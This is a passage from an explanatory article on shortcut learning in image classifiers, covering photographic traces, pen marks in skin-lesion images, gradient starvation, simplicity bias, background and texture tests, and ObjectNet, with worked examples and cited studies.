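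They trained a new ResNet50 for each value of p. On test pictures recompressed the same way as the training pictures, accuracy rose as the link grew stronger. On the original test pictures, weak links made no noticeable difference, but stronger links lowered accuracy by increasing amounts. A held-out test set with the same compression as the training set would therefore have favoured the networks that did worst on the original pictures.

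As p increased, the networks' internal representations also contained steadily more information about JPEG settings, from almost none at p = 0. Information about resizing and the camera's manufacturer and aperture increased too, though the researchers had linked none of these to the classes. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to fine traces in general. A network trained on the unaltered ImageNet-1k picked up the traces in its early layers and largely discarded them in the later ones, whereas one trained with a strong link kept them through to the last layer.

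JPEG settings come from processing after the picture is taken. To test the camera itself, Stojnić and colleagues turned to LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures that developers use to train vision-language models. About 40 million pictures in the version they used still carried a record of the camera. A program sorted their captions into 6,238 topics, which served as classes. The researchers then made three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each:

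- For the baseline they sampled at random, which gave a V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings.
- For the stronger link they kept only the 40 commonest topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, which gave 0.396.
- For the weaker link they cut the topics down to equal numbers within each combination, which gave 0.166.

The network trained on the subset with the strongest link was the most affected by the camera and the worst at recognising subjects. The network trained on the subset with the weakest link was the best at recognising subjects and tended to be the least affected by the camera. How much the networks revealed about the camera settings followed a less clear pattern.

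Together the two experiments are good evidence that links in the training data cause much of the sensitivity. But networks trained on artificial pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion were about as sensitive as networks trained on real photographs, even though those pictures were all saved with the same JPEG setting. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had reproduced the traces in its own training photographs, along with the links between those traces and the subjects. If it had not, some of the sensitivity must have another source.

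Without any artificial link, the effect is modest. For a ResNet50 trained on the ordinary ImageNet-1k, which labelled 78.2% of test pictures correctly, switching from the most helpful arrangement of JPEG settings to the most harmful lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The same switch for resizing lowered it by 4.2 points. Random changes to colour and sharpness during training reduced both effects. Unlike the network in the tank story, which relied only on the photography, these networks recognise the subject, though the photography influences them somewhat.

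### When a correlated cue is legitimate evidence

A dermatologist who suspects that a mole is cancerous may circle it with a pen or lay a ruler beside it before photographing it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2019 study in which Winkler and colleagues compared pictures of the same skin lesions with and without purple pen marks. The marks made a commercial network, Moleanalyzer-Pro, more likely to call a lesion malignant. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) cites a finding that skin markings led a network to rate several harmless moles as more suspicious, which significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless moles it recognised as harmless. Press coverage of another skin-cancer classifier, by Esteva and colleagues, reported the same problem with rulers.

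Branwen doubts that these are faults. Doctors mark the moles that worry them, so a mark is real evidence about a mole, and doctors are unlikely to stop measuring suspicious moles. Comparing pictures with and without marks shows that the network uses the marks, but not that it makes more mistakes in a clinic. He suggests that finding out would require trying the network in various hospitals and following up the patients.

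A usable test of a cue is whether its link to the label will hold where the classifier is used. Suppose that 60% of the marked moles in the training pictures were cancerous, compared with 10% of the unmarked ones. In a clinic where doctors mark moles for the same reasons and about as often, those percentages should stay roughly the same, and a network that ignored the marks would lose useful evidence. In a phone app for people worried about their own moles, no doctor has looked yet, so even a cancerous mole will have no mark. A ruler in the picture may mean only that the person was curious about the mole's size.

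Applying the test requires finding out what produces the link and whether the same cause will be present in the new setting. Dietterich's bubbles were linked to the insects because of the order in which students opened the boxes, so the link would end with the next batch of photographs. The link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia came from the patients the hospital treated and how its films were labelled. It may last for years at Mount Sinai, but it provides no information about patients in Indiana. A biologist who never moves a camera trap could reasonably let the network use the location, at least until the seasons or the animals change.

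A shortcut can also depend on when in a patient's treatment the image was taken. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show the tube, and a network could learn to detect that instead. Because other hospitals treat the condition in the same way, the network might still do well when tested on their archived X-rays. In an emergency department, however, the patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet, and the network might classify them as healthy.

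DeGrave and colleagues count a patient's sex as a shortcut because it isn't a sign of COVID-19 in the lungs. Under the test, though, sex would be legitimate evidence for as long as one sex really did have the disease more often in the population where doctors used the detector. Doctors might still not want the network to use it, since they already know the patient's sex and ordered the X-ray to learn something else. Pen marks raise the same problem when a dermatologist wants a second opinion. A network that relies on the marks may be accurate in that clinic, but its answer partly repeats the dermatologist's own suspicion.

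## Why training favours the accidental cue

Dietterich's insects were clearly visible among the bubbles, so a network could have learned to tell the insects apart by shape. It learned to use the bubbles instead, largely because of how training works. Using any cue that correlates with the label lowers the loss, whether or not the cue is part of the object. With gradient descent, the stepwise adjustment of the weights, the network learns strong, simple cues fastest. Once those cues fit most of the pictures, little error is left to make the network learn others.

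### A model with two cues

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how this happens. Imagine a tank detector that receives only two numbers for each picture. The label y is +1 for a tank and −1 for no tank. The first number is the target cue, which always equals y. The second is the brightness, which is 3y in 95% of the pictures and −3y in the other 5%. The detector answers "tank" when its score is above zero:

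score = w₁ × target cue + w₂ × brightness

The usual loss for two labels is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y × score)). With this loss, one quantity decides how strongly each picture pulls on the weights:

remaining error = 1 / (1 + e^(y × score))

The remaining error is close to 0 for a picture the detector gets confidently right, 0.5 when the score is zero, and close to 1 for a picture it gets confidently wrong. For each cue, a training step of size 1 averages y × cue × remaining error over all pictures and adds the result to that cue's weight.

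Both weights start at zero, so the remaining error is 0.5 for every picture. The first step gives:

w₁ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

w₂ = 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

In an ordinary picture, brightness now contributes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 to the score and the target cue only 0.5, although the target cue is more reliable. Size counts twice, because a larger cue gets a larger weight and that weight then multiplies a larger number. Nine pixels that each carried the brightness at size 1 would also contribute 4.05, since each would get a weight of 0.45. Brightness has this advantage in photographs because sunshine changes nearly every pixel, while a tank behind trees changes only a few.

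After this step the detector classifies the ordinary pictures correctly, with a remaining error of about 0.01, but gets the rare ones wrong, with a remaining error of 0.97. Only one picture in twenty is rare, but the rare pictures now make up about 95% of the loss and 83% of the total remaining error. Brightness points to the wrong label in these pictures, so they reduce its weight and increase the target cue's weight. The table continues the calculation over further steps.

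| Steps | Target cue's contribution | Brightness's contribution | Rare picture: score for the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.05 | −3.55 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.70 | −3.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.28 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 1.84 | +0.03 |

The detector learns the shortcut in one step but needs 23 to get the rare pictures right. Even then it keeps using brightness, whose contribution levels off at about 1.47. The target cue's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. It would take more than five million steps to reach ten times the contribution of brightness.

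Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this kind of model for an accidental cue of any size that agrees with the label at any rate. They compared gradient descent with the largest-margin rule, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training picture a score of at least 1 for the right label. Under certain conditions, a linear model like this one approaches that rule as training continues indefinitely. Here the largest-margin rule gives brightness no weight. But they proved that the accidental cue's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly the more often the cue agrees with the label.

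They also tested whether this happens in real networks. Their first training set contained two copies of the same pictures, with an accidental cue that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. For the second, they repeated the agreeing pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new pictures to fit, so the largest-margin rule is the same for both sets. Networks trained on the second set still relied more on the cue, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs.

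### When brightness always agrees

If brightness always agrees with the label, as in the tank story, the training set has no pictures with reversed brightness to correct the detector. The largest-margin weights are then 0.1 for the target cue and 0.3 for brightness, which give every training picture a score of 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1 for the right label. A detector that used only the target cue would need a weight of 1 to reach the same score, which would raise the sum of the squared weights from 0.1 to 1. A picture with reversed brightness scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the largest-margin detector misclassifies every tank on a cloudy day and every empty wood on a sunny one.

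More training would not help. Each picture changes the target and brightness weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so they keep that ratio at every step. The updates also shrink quickly. After one step the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, every picture scores 5 for the right label, and the remaining error is 0.007. The next step raises the target cue's weight from 0.5 to only 0.507. If the pictures had contained no brightness cue, the remaining error after the first step would have been 0.38, and the second step would have raised the weight to 0.88.

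This loss of signal is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Under the more general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. Starvation doesn't always remove the target cue, since networks often still encode a cue that barely affects their answers.

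The best evidence that starvation matters in practice comes from an experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to tell blond hair from dark. Only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men, so the person's sex was an accidental cue. Accuracy was 94.6% on average and 40.4% on the worst group. They then added a penalty on large scores, which discourages the network from becoming very confident because of one strong cue. Worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell to 91.6%. The network could therefore learn a better rule from the same pictures, though they had to tune four settings of the penalty for this task.

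Another of their experiments used handwritten digits in red or green, and the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 90% in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. In the test, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and the network's accuracy was 23.7%. This result is harder to interpret, because colour was the better predictor in training and so starvation isn't needed to explain it.

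With the penalty, the network scored 68.4% on the same test. It had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%. But the penalised network was less confident about colour, so the shape could outweigh it. The researchers had used the test conditions to choose the settings, so the improvement may be smaller in practice.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict every move by following the arrows, which leaves no error for it to learn chess from. They argue that learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and that the problem is failing to learn chess as well. They add that starvation can be useful when new pictures contain the same strong cues, because it keeps a network from fitting weak patterns that arose by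 chance.

### Memorising the exceptions

The two-cue detector could reduce its error on the rare pictures only by relying more on the target cue. A large network can also learn something peculiar to each rare picture. Suppose the detector has 20 training pictures, one with reversed brightness. Each picture also has a detail of size 3 found in no other, such as an arrangement of leaves. The largest-margin weights are now about 0.34 for the target cue, 0.19 for brightness, 0.41 for the rare picture's own detail and 0.03 for each of the other details.

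The rare picture scores 0.34 − 0.57 + 1.23 = 1.00 for the right label, so the detector gets all 20 pictures right. A new picture has none of these details, so only the two cues count. If its brightness is reversed, it scores 0.34 − 0.57 = −0.23 and the detector gets it wrong. The detector has memorised the exception and still relies on brightness for everything else.

Training favours memorising less as the number of exceptions grows. With 100 pictures in the same proportions, five of them reversed, the target cue contributes 0.69 and brightness 0.28. The detector therefore labels new pictures correctly whatever their brightness. Memorising five pictures requires more weight than using the target cue, which works for all 100. This makes it puzzling that a large network would memorise the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds.

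Sagawa and colleagues argue that a network that uses the target cue also has to memorise pictures, because that cue can be hard to read. In their main simulation, 300 of 3,000 examples contradicted the accidental cue, so a model that used only that cue would have to memorise them. The target cue was so noisy that even the best rule based on it alone would get about 16% of the examples wrong, leaving about 480 to memorise. Large models relied on the accidental cue, as expected from these counts. When half of the examples contradicted the accidental cue, a model that used only that cue would have had to memorise 1,500, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

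Nagarajan and colleagues object that this explanation needs an unreliable target cue, but an object's shape often determines the label completely. They point instead to the variety of real pictures. When they fitted largest-margin rules using only the target features, the rules needed larger weights as the number of digits or photographs grew. They suspect that larger collections include more unusual examples, but they do not establish the cause. A classifier can avoid these large weights by using the background for most pictures and the object's shape only for the few exceptions.

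For a linear model whose accidental cue has size 1, they derived limits on the weight w that this cue receives. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions by the target features, divided by the size needed to fit all the pictures that way. Then:

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If the exceptions are few and easy to fit, so that r is 0.04, the accidental cue gets a weight of at least 0.6. If they are nearly as hard to fit as the whole collection, so that r is 0.9, it gets at most 0.11. In both explanations, training ends at the rule with the smallest weights, but they differ on whether the target cue needs large weights because it is unreliable or because objects vary.

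### Simple cues and complex ones

The two cues in the tank model differed in size but were equally simple, since one weight was enough to use either. In real pictures, the accidental cue may also be simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A colour rule is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a shape rule is more complicated but almost always right.

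Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary a classifier would need if it used only that cue. Their simplest cue needed one piece, because positive examples lay on one side of a line and negative examples on the other. In a more complex cue, positive and negative examples alternated in five bands, which took four pieces to separate. One dataset had one simple cue and 49 of these complex ones, and each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly by itself.

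The researchers trained several types of network on this dataset and then scrambled cues in the test examples. When they scrambled the simple cue, the networks did no better than guessing. When they scrambled all 49 complex cues, the results did not change. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

They found the same with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always went with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet50, used only the digit, even though a network trained on the vehicles alone could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

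Networks can favour a simple cue even when more complex cues are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and every complex cue was always right. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. The networks had scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the ones where the simple cue was wrong. An extensive search over training settings did not change the outcome.

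A preference for large margins does not easily explain these results, because using all the cues together would have given a much larger margin than using only the simple one. Shah and colleagues proved that training a small network can still lead it to rely on the simple cue. Under gradient descent, the network seems to learn that cue first and then stop learning, as in gradient starvation.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary photographs, because their cues don't come in separate blocks that researchers can rank by complexity. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) noted that earlier work had relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. The paper proposed a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

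### Availability against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of an accidental cue. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right label in training, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated examples with two cues hidden among 100 numbers and varied the two properties independently. The target cue indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the accidental cue did so no more often. They made the accidental cue more available by increasing its size, or by transforming the target cue so that a network needed more steps to recover it.

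Some reliance on the accidental cue was justified here, because the best statistical rule for these examples also used it. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the cue than that rule did. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the larger one. If the accidental cue was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The results are averages over ten runs, which matters because networks that differ only in their random starting weights can generalise differently.

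The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape was a cue to the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet18 relied too much on the circle's colour, even though it predicted the label less well than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them, so their size could be one reason networks use them.

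The Waterbirds dataset gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues kept the bird a 99% reliable guide to the label and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much faster than it would for the best statistical rule. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on those pictures. These results are good evidence that availability matters, because the changes left the reliability of both cues the same.

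One result from Hermann and colleagues seems to contradict the two-cue model. Their linear models, which only multiply by weights and add, showed almost no bias towards the larger cue, whereas the tank detector, which is also linear, relied heavily on brightness because brightness was the larger cue. The difference comes from the training examples. In Hermann and colleagues' data, neither cue was perfect and no linear rule could fit every example. Such data have one best set of weights, and tripling the size of a cue divides its best weight by three, which leaves its influence unchanged. In the tank story, many sets of weights fit every picture, and the size of the cues determines which set training reaches. With 95% agreement, size matters mainly in the early steps of training.

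Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for a simplified network with a nonlinear hidden layer. The cue with the larger a × μ has more influence, where a is the cue's size and μ is its average distance from zero on the side of the right label, divided by its spread. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, so the less reliable cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. However, the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the rule determines which cue has more influence but not how much more.

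Later work suggests that a cue's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate than this. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability instead of setting it in advance, and reports that a shortcut's availability rises with its correlation with the label. The Waterbirds dataset contained more than one shortcut, because the large majority of landbirds had itself become one. The measure detected a shortcut that the network learned faster than the intended labels, but could not detect one that it learned more slowly. Stojnić and colleagues' experiment with recompressed photographs also suggests that the two properties are connected, since a stronger link to the label made networks more sensitive to a cue that people can hardly see.

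### Coarse and fine patterns

Researchers can also study which cues are easy for a network by splitting pictures into frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which form broad areas of light and dark, to high frequencies, which form fine detail. When networks learn to predict a quantity, they tend to fit the low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also holds when networks learn to assign labels.

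One experiment used four datasets of small artificial pictures. Each dataset had four classes, and one of these used only a single band of frequencies, from the lowest band in the first dataset to the highest in the last. A ResNet18 learned this class first in all four datasets. How easily the network learned a cue depended on how clearly the cue set one class apart, not on whether it was coarse or fine.

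Wang and colleagues then trained networks on photographs from ten classes of ImageNet. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the loss rose, and kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised it most. When images contained only the frequencies selected for zebras, a ResNet18 still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also classified 12% of the other pictures as zebras. The researchers use the term "frequency shortcut" for a small set of frequencies that can produce a class label in this way.

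Training on pictures with altered textures, meant to make networks rely more on shape, replaced one shortcut with another. The share of zebras that the network recognised from pictures reduced to certain frequencies fell to 6%, but it now recognised 98% of Siamese cats from pictures reduced in this way. It also labelled 55% of other pictures "Siamese cat" when they were reduced to the same frequencies as the cats.

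Some of these shortcuts, such as a zebra's stripes, are real features of the object rather than accidental cues. Relying on them still causes errors. For example, the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-striped clothes "zebra". One of the outside tests is less convincing because it counted "zebra" as the right answer for pictures of horses. The ResNet18 gave that answer for only 3% of them. Wang and colleagues read this as a failure to learn the animal's shape, but a good zebra detector should also reject horses.

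### The effect of model size

Larger networks can represent more complicated rules, but Sagawa and colleagues found that they relied more on simple accidental cues than smaller networks did when training gave rare groups extra weight, so that every group counted equally in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test pictures in its worst group, while the largest ones misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training picture. Average error fell as networks grew on both datasets.

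Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A small model can't memorise the rare pictures, so when those pictures count for more, it has to find a rule that works for them too. A large model can memorise each one, and then the extra weight has little effect. With standard training, they found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Their results therefore show that greater size can stop extra weighting from working, but not that it makes ordinary training worse.

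Hermann and colleagues found that, in ordinary training on artificial data, networks with more layers relied more on an accidental cue that was 64 times as large as the target cue but slightly less predictive. Wang and colleagues compared two standard networks on photographs and found no such trend. The larger network, ResNet50, recognised only 16% of zebras from their most important frequencies, compared with 80% for ResNet18, but it had a shortcut for airliners that ResNet18 lacked and a stronger one for container ships.

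## Detecting shortcuts by changing the test images

A classifier can score well on a held-out test and still rely on a shortcut. The simplest way to look for one is to change the test images and see how the classifier's answers change. This requires no access to the weights, so it also works on commercial systems. The results are hard to interpret, because accuracy can drop for reasons other than a shortcut.

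### Accuracy by group

If the suspected cue is recorded for every test image, testers don't need to alter the images. They can compare accuracy across groups defined by label and cue, as Sagawa and colleagues did with Waterbirds. A classifier that does much worse where the cue conflicts with the label has probably used the cue.

This inference is only probable because the groups may differ in other ways. *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024), a paper on medical imaging, warns that splitting patients by one attribute can unbalance others, such as the imaging device or the presence of surgical markings. A gap between men and women might then come from the markings. One group may also be harder for any classifier, for example if a disease looks less typical in older patients.

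Accuracy is also hard to estimate precisely for small groups. If a classifier gets 12 of 20 rare pictures right, its accuracy is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

### Pictures without the object

Another approach is to remove the object and test whether a network can still classify the picture. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs, insects and vehicles. It has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. In one version, they cut out a rectangle around each object and filled the hole with repeated copies of a strip of the background. A ResNet50 trained only on these pictures correctly classified 50.3% of new pictures altered the same way and 49.1% of unaltered pictures, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing.

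This result shows that the backgrounds carry information about the label, but not that a classifier trained on whole pictures uses it, since the classifier could have learned to recognise the objects instead. The same goes for Zech and colleagues' finding that small regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital.

A more informative test is to give the background pictures to a classifier trained on whole pictures. A ResNet50 trained on a larger set of whole pictures from the nine classes classified 43.6% of the backgrounds correctly, and one trained on all of ImageNet classified 17.8% correctly, so both had learned something about backgrounds. But a classifier has to give some answer, and one that answers "cow" for an empty field might still rely on the animal when there is one.

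Removing the object can also leave traces of it. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against plain black, and it still got about 23% of the background pictures right despite never having seen a background. They think it could use the size of the rectangle to estimate the size of the missing object. A fair baseline may therefore be nearer 23% than 11%. In another version, they blacked out only the object, leaving its silhouette, and a network trained on those pictures reached 70.9%.

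### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues tested whether classifiers use the background when the object is visible. They cut out the objects with an automatic outlining program and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. The new background came from the same class, a random class, or the next class on a fixed list. In the last case, objects of a given class always got backgrounds from the same wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet50 networks that differ only in their training pictures.

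| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on about four times as many pictures | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Background from the same class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 71.3% |
| Background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| Background from the next class | 48.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| Black background | 63.2% | 84.1% | 74.9% |

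The difference between the second and third rows, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, is meant to measure how much a classifier relies on backgrounds. It is 20.2 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Comparing random backgrounds with the unaltered pictures would exaggerate the effect, because pasting itself lowers accuracy. The first network lost 12 points even when the new background came from the right class. The network trained on random backgrounds, which gave no information about the class, shows no gap, so the test appears to measure what it should.

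A ResNet50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points, which Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it. The networks they tested that did better on ImageNet were better at guessing from the background alone, but wrong backgrounds misled them less.

The paper also reports two worst-case results. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the many backgrounds tried made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of the other objects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

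Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. They counted the pictures that it classified correctly when unaltered but incorrectly on a random background. This estimate is probably too high, because pasting alone lowered accuracy by 12 points. The background seemed to have misled the network in about 3% of the unaltered pictures.

### Texture against shape

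Cutting an object out of its background does not separate its shape from its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to make images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. (A CNN is a convolutional network.) Their best-known image shows a cat with an elephant's skin, which a ResNet50 labelled "Indian elephant".

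They combined pictures of objects and of textures from 16 categories, such as bears, bottles and clocks, into 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues. Four networks had classified all the original pictures correctly, so each cue was usable by itself. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, known as shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

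shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet50) and 17.2% (VGG-16), so all four chose texture more often than shape.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias was 81%, which shows that the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures, not the network's design. Another experiment showed that ordinary ImageNet encourages this preference because small patches are often enough to identify a picture. A network that could only combine evidence from patches nine pixels wide had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers trained and tested the same design on repainted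 pictures, the figure was 10.0%.

An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so its texture is not an accidental cue like a background. The result matters mainly because it shows a difference between networks and people, and because a classifier that depends on texture should fail on drawings. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and outlines. But these pictures also looked unlike anything in the training set, so Geirhos and colleagues relied on the repainted ones instead.

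Later researchers have raised several objections to the repainted pictures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that transferring the texture also transferred colour and pieces of outline. The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape filled only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about the background, finding that removing the texture around the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

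*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score can also mislead. A network that recognises the shape in 80% of the pictures and the texture in 20% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises them in 8% and 2%. In the paper's tests, convolutional networks that could choose among all the ImageNet labels instead of only 16 gave the shape's label for 4% of the pictures on average and the texture's for 21%, so most answers were neither. People also had trouble, especially with textures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their answers agreed at 0.73 when they had to name the shape and 0.29 when they had to name the texture.

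Kim and colleagues made new pictures that clearly show either a shape or a texture, but not both. A ResNet50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these pictures, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the repainted ones. They had selected ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, which may partly explain the balance.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy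 on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |

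The ResNet50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy without the texture but lost nearly three quarters of it when the object's parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shape of small parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

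This experiment and the earlier one measure different things, so they contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. Suppose a network adds 3 points to a label's score for the right texture and 2 for the right shape, and any score above zero gives the right answer. Removing either cue leaves a score above zero, so the network still answers correctly and, judged by removal, depends on neither. But if an image combines one animal's texture with another's shape, the network chooses the animal with the matching texture, by 3 points to 2. A network can therefore prefer texture whenever the cues disagree and still classify well without it.

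Removing cues has its own weakness, which is that nobody knows how much shuffling equals how much smoothing. A larger loss may mean that the network depended more on that cue, or only that the alteration did more damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that doesn't come from a neural network, and calculated how well these separate the categories:

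J = spread between the category averages / spread within the categories

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If an alteration lowers J from 0.8 to 0.6, the damage is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. The study then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from the blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture after all.

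Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations, so the matching may not explain the reversed result. In a preliminary test before the matching, at one chosen strength of each alteration, four of the five networks already lost more from blurring than from warping. Blurring also weakens texture less precisely than the filter Burgert and colleagues used in their main experiment, and their own measurements show that blurring damages edges more. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks and measurements they chose.

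The texture result still holds for the repainted pictures, where ordinary ImageNet networks usually followed texture and people followed shape. Whether those networks depend more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs is still unsettled.

### New photographs

Researchers can also take new pictures in which the usual cues no longer go together, instead of altering existing ones. ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known collection of this kind for everyday objects. *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021), which adds spoken captions to the collection, explains that all the photographs were newly taken, not gathered from the internet, and that the collectors controlled the camera's viewpoint. The collectors also had people photograph the objects against unusual backgrounds and in unfamiliar positions.

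ObjectNet shares 113 kinds of object with ImageNet, so classifiers trained on ImageNet can be tested on them without further training. Its licence forbids using the images to tune a classifier, so they remain an independent test. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that the performance of the leading classifiers of the time dropped by about 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

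A drop of that size shows that the classifiers depended on something ObjectNet changed, but not which change mattered, because background, position and viewpoint all changed together. ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in a way that was probably unintended. According to a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), many ObjectNet pictures show several objects in a cluttered scene, whereas ImageNet pictures often show one by itself. A classifier might therefore be marked wrong for correctly naming an object other than the labelled one. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) says the drop could be "merely due to" this, and proposes cropping each picture to a box around the labelled object before testing the classifier. However, cropping also removes much of the background, so a better score on the crops would not show whether the other objects or the background had caused the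 errors.

### Edited pictures with a graded change

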